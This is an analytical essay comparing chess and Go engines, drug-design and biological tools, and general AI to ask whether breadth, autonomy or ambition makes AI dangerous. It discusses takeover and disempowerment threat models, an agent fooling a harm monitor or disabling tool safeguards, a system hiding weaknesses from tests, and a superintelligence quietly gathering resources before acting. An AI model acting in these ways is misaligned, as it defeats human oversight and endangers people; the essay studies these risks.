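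The scientists decided not to narrow the list down or test anything on it. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She is right that a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon. But the program's rediscovery of real chemical weapons suggests that its scores were informative, and reversing its objective took very little work.

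MegaSyn is about as narrow as Stockfish and works in a broadly similar way, by generating candidates and scoring them. Reversing Stockfish's scores would make it choose losing moves, whereas reversing MegaSyn's scores produced a list of poisons. The difference is that MegaSyn deals with molecules, which people can make and use on one another.

Biologists have many such tools. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the result: 13 tools rated "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 rated "Amber". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that 61.5% of the tools in the top category, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards at all. (The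 colours rate what somebody could do with a tool, and don't record any actual harm.)

These tools are improving quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies concluded that no existing tool could design a new virus, and that nobody knew of a dataset that could train one to (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). In August 2026 The New York Times (2026) described a study in which scientists at the Arc Institute used Evo, a model that learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, to write about 700,000 candidate virus genomes. The scientists made 285 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. All 16 resemble a natural virus that infects only bacteria, and the scientists had excluded viruses that infect people from Evo's training data. The National Academies' conclusion is therefore out of date for small viruses similar to known ones, but nobody has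 shown that a model can design a radically new virus or one that spreads among people.

Laws that define dangerous AI by its breadth would mostly miss these programs. Biosecurity rules in the United States concentrate on the physical steps. On 5 November 2026 the White House announced that scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which check customers and the sequences they order. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), this policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of the design tools. That seems a reasonable place to start, because a designed pathogen can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the policy depends on the suppliers' software recognising dangerous sequences that have never existed before.

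General models make narrow tools easier to misuse. Many biological tools need an expert to prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the results, and AI agents can increasingly do this work for non-experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may create risks that neither technology poses to the same degree alone. Testing only the agent or only the tool could therefore miss the danger. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside the tools won't be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

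All these cases depend on people. Somebody has to choose the harmful goal, make the substance and release it, and if everyone involved stopped, MegaSyn would do nothing. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't *trying* to spread. An AI system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

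A virus is an intermediate case. It multiplies without anyone's help and can kill millions of people, although it has no intelligence. A bad enough pandemic could end human dominance, but the virus would not be in charge afterwards. The claim that dangerous systems are the ones with broad abilities is therefore false about catastrophes in general. It may still be true of systems that could take power themselves, the subject of Bostrom's comparison with gorillas.

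### How many weaknesses a winner can have

A system might be able to take control without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming people in virtually all domains. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post by a chess player on the forum LessWrong, uses the chess engine Stockfish to explain why. It includes a position in which White has more pieces but no way to break through. White can move the rooks around forever, and Black only has to keep moving the king. Chess players call this a fortress, and even a beginner can see that the game will be a draw.

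Stockfish thinks White is winning. It counts the extra pieces, and its search doesn't reach far enough ahead to find out that they are useless. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and Stockfish corrects its judgement only when that limit comes within range of its search. Leela Chess Zero does no better in these positions. Yet either engine would crush any human in a match. The author expects that an AI that dominated humans at everything except the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could similarly take over the world. (The best models now solve more than 90% of those puzzles, but any other isolated weakness would do for the argument.)

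According to one reply to the post, the weakness has lasted because fortresses are rare. Stockfish's developers test every proposed change by having the new version play large numbers of games against the old one. Programmers know several ways to detect fortresses, but none has won enough extra points in these tests to justify the more complicated code.

It hardly ever matters *in games against other versions of Stockfish*, though, and Go programs have shown that such tests can mislead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations before every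 move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it can no longer save the stones. Human experts have learned to beat several superhuman programs with this trick, without a computer's help. The attacker is otherwise weak at Go and loses to most amateurs.

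These results can't fit on a single rating scale. The attacker's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. KataGo would beat an amateur essentially every time, so its rating should be far above the amateur's. The attacker should then beat the amateur even more easily than KataGo does, but it loses.

KataGo's developer and other researchers have tried to repair the weakness, with limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

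- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of the time.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against a newly improved attacker. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games.
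- They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind was to blame. It fell for the ring attack as well.

More search helped the defenders, but one attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against after a short explanation.

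An opponent can rarely force Stockfish into a fortress, and one who does usually gets only a draw, whereas KataGo's attackers could steer it into the losing pattern in game after game. So before taking comfort in an AI system's weaknesses, one would want to know whether its opponents can find them in time and exploit them.

People defending themselves against a hostile AI would have some of the advantages that Wang and colleagues had against KataGo. Developers hold copies of their own models and can test them as often as they like before release, so a specialist program that takes little computing power to train might find a weakness in a much more capable general one. But Wang and colleagues' attacker practised over an enormous number of games on a KataGo that never changed, and nobody can rehearse a real struggle for control that way. A system would be harder to exploit if it learned from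 its defeats, and it might hide its weaknesses if it knew about the tests.

People also have many predictable weaknesses, such as trusting a confident voice, and AI systems can practise exploiting them in a vast number of conversations. So although a powerful system's uneven abilities make it beatable, they don't make it safe.

### Breadth without a single broad system

A world full of AI might contain no general system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. One service would develop new services. Together they could do anything people want done, and even speed up their own improvement, but no single system would have a goal that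 covered the whole collection.

In Drexler's picture, Good's intelligence explosion could happen without an intelligent machine that redesigns itself. A service that trains image classifiers hands over the result and stops, much as Stockfish does after sending back a move. Drexler thinks this shows that society could have superintelligent abilities without creating a superintelligent agent. He doesn't think it would make the world safe, since people could order harmful services too.

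In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from a similar picture but argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to work, fight and pay taxes. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and what the economy produces depends less on what they want.

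The state's incentives change too. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if the taxes come from AI companies instead. Citizens could vote to protect their position, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. A company that kept close human control over its decisions would lose business to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think people might be comfortable for a long time because the economy would be growing, even as their share of influence over it shrank.

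So Drexler's safeguard may not be enough. Each service could do exactly what its owner asked and the overall result could still be bad for nearly everyone, just as traffic jams can form without any bad drivers. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

Their argument does need breadth, however. Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A calculator still needed someone who understood what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could replace people across nearly all cognitive work, leaving them no other work to move to. A thousand narrow programs could do that as well as one general program could. The argument therefore depends on how much human work the programs cover together,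 which a test of any single system's generality wouldn't measure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. But people who are losing their incomes and political power may well strike, riot or elect governments that shut down data centres, and any of these could slow AI down long before human influence was gone. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that slowed AI down would fall behind its rivals. That may be true, but then the outcome depends on international politics as well as on the technology.

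### Ability without ambition

General ability may also be less dangerous than it sounds, if the system that has it doesn't want anything. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
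- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

Stockfish plans, in a sense, but only on the board, and it lacks the other two properties: strategic awareness and advanced capability in tasks that confer power. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, might come close to meeting the capability condition, but it doesn't plan at all. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from systems with all three properties at about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

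The capability condition says "some set of tasks", so a system could meet it while being poor at most things. But strategic awareness requires broad understanding. To know what power would bring it, a system has to understand money, computers, laws and the people who might switch it off. A system could understand all this and still have few outstanding skills. An AI that was superhuman only at persuasion, and ordinary at everything else, might therefore qualify, but a superhuman chess engine would not, because it lacks this understanding.

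LeCun, who denies that general intelligence exists, also denies that intelligence of any kind brings a wish to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals have survival instincts, and some social species compete for dominance, because evolution favoured these traits. It adds that designers don't have to build such instincts into machines, and that intelligence doesn't create them.

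This is a good argument against expecting machines to be ambitious by nature. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot protects its power supply only as a means to winning games. LeCun has replied that designers can give machines objectives that act as guardrails, such as never harming people. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether designers know how to do this reliably.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is one of those critics. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues describe another way a machine could acquire human drives. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, and people want to survive and sometimes deceive one another to get what they want. A model could pick up these tendencies from the text even though it never evolved.

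Bengio nevertheless agrees with LeCun that intelligence can exist without ambition, and he wants to design AI that way. He and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to work out how probable each answer to a question is. A company could ask how likely a drug is to cause liver damage, and the system would give a probability and an explanation, with no preference about whether anyone took the drug.

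A system might acquire goals by accident. If training rewards it for accurate forecasts and people act on what it predicts, it could improve its score by making self-fulfilling forecasts, such as predicting a bank run. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by training the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world, and by having it make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

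Scientist AI is also meant to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent risk of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If the risk per action is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%. These figures assume that the estimates are right, even when a clever agent tries to make a harmful action look harmless.

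The most serious difficulty is that such a system is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could ask Scientist AI which of twenty emails would be most likely to win a contract, send the best one, report the reply and ask again. A short program could do all of this without a person. Together, the program and Scientist AI would pursue a goal over many steps, using Scientist AI's knowledge of the world. Bengio and colleagues' precautions are meant to stop goals from arising inside the system, but they can't stop an owner from adding them. So the proposal shows how general ability might exist without danger, as long as the system's owners choose not to turn it into an agent.

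### The pressure to build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that "tool" AIs, which give advice and wait for a person to act on it, won't remain tools. One of his reasons is that the person is slow and expensive. If one trading firm's program waits thirty seconds for approval of each trade, while a competitor's program trades within a millisecond, the first firm will lose money until it removes the human.

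Gwern's other reason is that agents become more intelligent than passive systems, which have to learn from whatever people give them. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. AlphaZero's search is a small example, since it spends its simulations on the moves that seem most worth examining. If Gwern is right, developers who want only good answers will still end up building agents, because agents will give better answers.

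Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to build systems that plan, and says planning might appear as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Events since 2016 have mostly fit Gwern's argument. ChatGPT began as a program that answered questions. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were increasingly focused on building general agents.

Economic pressure has limits, though. Airliners can fly most of a route on autopilot, but the law still requires pilots. Regulators could similarly require a person to approve certain decisions, although this would slow the work down. Gwern's argument also gives more reason to expect autonomous systems than ambitious ones. A trading program acts on its own thousands of times a day but, like Stockfish, has no representation of its off switch. The pressure he describes would produce Carlsmith's dangerous systems only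 where customers want both autonomy and a broad understanding of the world. Unfortunately, many companies would like to have AI employees, which would combine the two.

### Two proposals for keeping the parts separate

If the danger comes from a combination of properties, people could try to prevent the combination and keep most of the benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the risk increases, but not systems that are strong in all three.

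In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, instead proposed AI that is far better than people at solving particular problems but works within limits that people set. His main example is a medical superintelligence that would diagnose diseases better than any doctor. It would not need to be good at everything or to improve itself without supervision.

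Aguirre's three properties are a convenient way to compare the systems in this debate:

| System | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | superhuman at chess | very low | very low |
| MegaSyn | high at one task | low | low |
| Scientist AI | high | high | none, by design |
| Suleyman's medical superintelligence | superhuman in medicine | limited to its domain | limited |
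| What Aguirre would prohibit | high | high | high |

Suleyman's plan relies mainly on the boundaries of a domain, and medicine's boundaries are much less definite than those of chess. A doctor has to understand what patients say, notice when they are hiding something, and know about their work, families and habits. Medicine also includes pharmacology, where MegaSyn went from designing cures to designing poisons after one change to its scoring. A system with superhuman knowledge of how to heal the body would also know a great deal about how to harm it.

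Microsoft's own work suggests how hard it is to keep such a system narrow. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) reported that the company's diagnostic system had solved about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases. Practising doctors, working without colleagues or reference books, solved about 20%. The system reached that score by having OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, play several doctors discussing each case. The product was confined to medicine, but the model inside it could also write software and play chess. In his essay, Suleyman also looks forward to an AI companion for everyone, which would have to handle roughly the full range of things that come up in a person's life.

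Aguirre has to say when a system is too autonomous, though he doesn't have to define the limits of medicine. Autonomy is easy to add after a model is finished, so a general model that a regulator approved because it only answered questions might be running a business a week later. Partly for this reason, Aguirre proposes a limit that is harder for developers to get around. He would cap the computation used to train any one model at 10^27 operations, ten thousand times the threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, and also cap the speed at which the model runs.

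Such a cap would be much easier to check than autonomy or generality. But it would apply equally to systems with no autonomy, such as Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues expect to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. A cap might therefore hold back one of the few designs intended to make general ability safe. It also would not have stopped MegaSyn, which produced its 40,000 molecules on a 2015 Mac.

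## How much superior intelligence wins outside a closed game

A limit like Aguirre's is worth imposing only if a highly intelligent, general and autonomous system could defeat people who were trying to stop it. In chess, an engine rated 700 Elo points above a human takes nearly every point. But chess favors the better thinker unusually strongly, and a machine trying to win a war or corner a market would lack most of what makes Stockfish so hard to beat.

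### What chess gives the better thinker

Chess players can see the whole board. They know all the rules, start with equal forces, and can find out what a move leads to without playing it. They never have to run an experiment or talk anyone into helping. Little of this is true of war, business or science:

| Chess | War | Business | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides see everything | Armies hide their forces and plans | Rivals keep secrets | Much of nature is still unobserved |
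| The rules are fixed and known | Weapons and alliances change | Laws, prices and tastes change | The laws of nature are fixed, but nobody knows them all |
| Forces start equal | Rarely | Rarely | Usually there is no opponent, but budgets differ |
| Simulation is exact and nearly free | No | No | Only in mathematics and parts of physics |
| No experiments | Commanders learn from battles | Firms have to put products on sale | Most fields depend on them |
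| No allies | Armies need soldiers and suppliers | Firms need staff, lenders and customers | Laboratories need equipment and money |

These differences don't all hurt the better thinker equally. Hidden information and luck make a single contest less predictable, but a small edge adds up over many contests. A trader with a 54% chance of winning each bet has about a 99% chance of winning more than half of 1,000 independent bets. The same edge barely helps someone who has to win ten times in a row, which would happen about 0.2% of the time (0.54¹⁰). A machine plotting in secret might be in that position, because a single failure could expose it.

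Running experiments and winning allies take time, so a machine that depends on them gains less from thinking quickly. Unequal forces could matter most, because a large enough disadvantage can outweigh any lead in skill.

### Knowledge that thinking can't supply

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, based his case against an AI takeover on these differences. He argued in 2023 that more computing power always helps a chess engine because chess has simple rules and no hidden information, but that knowledge is the scarce input in most other work. A physics student might reach the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks, but reading another 180 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics. Lee suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

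New knowledge often takes trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light bulb filament. Much existing knowledge is also private, scattered among millions of people and organisations, and Lee doubts that armies and weapons makers would share theirs with a rogue AI. (He borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it in 1945 against central planning.)

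Lee asked Bostrom about the trial and error a machine would need to build the microscopic weapons factories Bostrom had imagined. Bostrom agreed this was a challenge, but said a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement. That will work for some inventions, but the designer still has to know which uncertainties to allow for, and people usually learn that from experiments.

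A reader of Lee's essay objected that chess is also far too large to search completely, so engines already depend on rough judgement, and that DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat almost all humans at StarCraft, where players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. AlphaStar's success is a good argument against the idea that hidden information alone protects people. It is a weaker argument against Lee's main point, because AlphaStar could practise StarCraft as many times as needed and nobody can practise a war that way.

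Lee's expectation that AI would level off has already proved wrong in mathematics, where general models have helped to solve long-standing open problems. But a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory or anyone's permission, so mathematics is closer to chess than most fields. Biology is a harder test. The Arc Institute's scientists still needed a laboratory to find out which of Evo's virus genomes worked, as Lee would expect, but they didn't need a very long series of trials. Lee also seems too confident about military secrets, since a superhuman hacker wouldn't need anyone to share them.

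*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to physics. A machine needs a source of energy however intelligent it is, and it would probably need experiments to design a fusion power plant. The essay treats AlphaZero as a preview of superintelligence. AlphaZero mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

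The essay also predicts that if AlphaZero started without its queen, it would play like someone rated 1500, whom a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush". It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so losing a queen should lower its rating by around 2,000 points. Chess programmers have since come close to testing this prediction.

### Skill against material

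A strong player who gives "odds" starts the game without one or more pieces. Odds games measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, which is very hard to measure elsewhere.

In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Komodo's lead of about 900 Elo points would normally give it 99.5 points in a hundred games. Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon* describes how he blundered and lost the first game, then won the other five by making the games as simple as possible. He exchanged queens even when this meant losing a pawn, and chose openings that kept the board blocked.

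That November, a new version of Komodo called Dragon played Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Dragon played White in all eight games and started without two of its pawns (Copeland, *Nakamura To Play New 'Dragon' Engine In Odds Match*). It won five games and drew three. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, thought Nakamura had played too quickly and let messages distract him, so the score may overstate the engine's strength. In *Dragon versus Nakamura*, Kaufman (2020) also wrote that he believed no engine would ever beat a top player in a series of rapid games after giving up a rook.

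Kaufman now helps run a set of odds-playing programs based on Leela Chess Zero. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 these programs were beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games at rook odds. It also covers a tournament of slow games against a mostly young field with an average rating of 2166. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives Nakamura's results, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives those of Jeffery Xiong, another elite grandmaster.

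| Match | What the engine gave up | Time per player | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo v Smerdon | a knight | rapid | 1–5 |
| Dragon v Nakamura | two pawns | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 6.5–1.5 |
| Leela v Nakamura | a knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Leela v Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Leela v grandmasters in the world top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
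| Leela v the Jerusalem field | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Leela v Xiong | its queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to finish that last challenge with more wins than losses. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games in it at the same time limit.

An ordinary engine plays badly at odds because, like AlphaGo in a lost position, it doesn't set traps for an opponent who might make a mistake. Leela's odds programs use networks and settings meant for such positions and keep the game complicated. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

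*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* says extra time helps the weaker player, here the human, much more than the player giving odds. At slow time limits, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 should break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. A grandmaster rated above 2600 should therefore win with an extra knight and plenty of time.

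When Leela plays blitz without its queen, a human now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, usually rated about 2400, to break even. That is about 900 points above the essay's estimate. The essay could still be right about long games, and about AlphaZero, which had no special training for playing at odds. But subtracting 200 points for each pawn's worth of material greatly underestimated what a program could do once its developers worked on the problem.

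Both sceptics and people worried about superintelligent AI can cite these games. Sceptics can argue that enough extra material beats any amount of skill, and that careful players can steer a far more skilled opponent into positions where its skill doesn't help. Those who are worried can reply that the necessary handicap keeps growing, and faster than even Kaufman expected.

The handicaps are also smaller than they sound. With the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, each side starts with 39 points of material besides the king. A player without a rook has 34 points, or 87% of the opponent's material, and a player without a queen has 77%. An AI system that turned against humanity while it owned no factories, weapons or land would start much further behind.

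Odds chess is a poor guide to the most a superintelligent system could do because, as people who worry about superintelligence point out, the engine still has to obey the rules. Leela can't bribe Nakamura, take back its rook or recruit his pawns, whereas a general system could act outside the game. But the rules also restrict the humans, who weren't allowed to consult Stockfish. Any of them could have beaten Leela easily with Stockfish's help and an extra rook. If people defending themselves have AI systems nearly as good as the attacker's, and those systems stay on their side, the difference in resources may decide the outcome.

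### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superior intelligence would win for a different reason. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. It replaces the "slippery" concept of intelligence with capability, the ability to do a task well, and power, the ability to change one's surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They argue that humans became powerful through technology and that AI is another such technology, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI.

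*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, recalls that Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one engine from 1998, and argued until at least 2017 that they beat engines playing alone. According to the reply, the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. A person with Stockfish now plays as well as Stockfish by following its recommendations. The person still has all the power, because Stockfish can't stop them from closing it. But someone who can't tell good advice from bad has little basis for overruling a machine, and that could weaken human control over a system with wider aims than winning at chess.

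Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, they think, some error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and people already do almost as well as is possible. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans working in teams, and they predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the prediction in full.

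Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

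In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It adds that AI systems might be copying the market prices they are given, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

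Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these complaints are fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market prices they were shown. The test may therefore be poor at telling very good forecasters apart.

The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by entering ten current professionals and the ten best bots in the same contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

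| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

By December 2026 the prediction about forecasting had not failed, because no AI system had clearly passed trained humans. But the bots had gone from far behind to level in about a year, and nothing in the scores yet suggests that they will stop there. The next year or two should show whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

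The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the difference at about five percentage points. In the last of the four experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

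This undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, because if expert persuaders were close to the limit of what persuasion can do, nobody should have been able to beat them so consistently. It doesn't refute the prediction itself, since giving to a good charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from producing a lot of relevant information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Leela's advantage in odds games also shrinks when its opponents get more time.

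The distinction between capability and power is better supported than the predictions. Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion was working outside experiments and found none, although every political campaign can use the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI's advantage in persuasion probably doesn't extend to the wider world yet. Participants in an experiment have agreed to a conversation that most voters would quit. Outside the lab, an AI would first have to get and keep people's attention, and even then rival campaigns could use AIs of their own.

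### What more thinking buys

Chess engines get stronger when they search for longer, but each doubling of the search tends to add fewer Elo points than the one before. One reason is that games between very strong players usually end in draws. A player who wins two games in a hundred and draws the rest is only about seven Elo points stronger than the opponent, and even a perfect player can't gain many points against an opponent that almost never loses.

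Engine ratings therefore understate how much engines can still gain against people. Astral Codex Ten uses handicaps, which are a better measure. When computers first overtook the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give humans the advantage again. It now takes about 2.4 pawns, and progress toward the third pawn has been a little slower than toward the first two. If computing power doubled every two years over that period, it doubled about 14 times, and each doubling added between a tenth and a sixth of a pawn, even counting every improvement in software.

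People benefit from more thinking too. Leela's performance at rook odds was about 590 points lower in the 90-minute games than in the three-minute ones. In a game of 60 moves the humans had 24 times as long to think, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth nearly 130 points to them. (This is rough, because the opponents in the slow games were much weaker players.)

How far these figures apply elsewhere depends on why the returns diminish. Some events are unpredictable, which limits forecasters much as draws limit chess players. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that is ahead of the best human forecasters by the equivalent of three pawns. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, the AI would give it 62% on average. That would be worth a fortune to a trader. One company's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its forecasting AI had turned $35 into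 $2 million in seven months, but couldn't repeat this because it had already taken the easy money. An edge of this size still wouldn't let a machine foresee how each step of a long plan would turn out.

In mathematics, there is no opponent who can hold a stronger machine to a draw. New theorems may get harder to find, but a machine that thinks for longer can keep finding them. The diminishing returns in chess are therefore a better guide to contests between sides that are already good at avoiding defeat than to discovery.

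### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares answer much of this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how, because anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves would play as well as it does. So when critics ask exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the lack of a detailed answer should reassure anyone. They also argue that humans don't stay competitive just because perfect play is out of reach. Stockfish makes mistakes, such as misjudging fortresses, but it only has to play better than its opponent.

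This is a good reply to Kasparov's complaint that predictions of doom contain few specifics, and it also answers much of the Effective Altruism Forum essay. AlphaZero's 24 losses came against Stockfish, another chess engine, so they give a human player no reason to expect to win. The conservation of energy limits people as much as machines.

But we can predict that Stockfish will win because engines have played humans so many times from an equal start. When one side gives up a piece, even people who know chess well guess badly. Smerdon writes that three quarters of the chess players who answered a survey before his match wrongly expected a resounding win for Komodo. A few months later, Kaufman underestimated the engine at rook odds. Predictions improved only after people had played many odds games, and there has never been a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Lee and the other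 sceptics dispute that the more intelligent side would win from so far behind, so assuming that it would begs the question.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence wouldn't fight from that position. It would first acquire money, computers and human helpers, and companies that want AI employees might hand over much of this willingly. This is plausible, and it is the biggest flaw in the comparison with odds chess, because Leela can't quietly collect extra pieces before the game starts. The outcome would then depend on whether people noticed what the machine was doing while they still had the resources to stop it.
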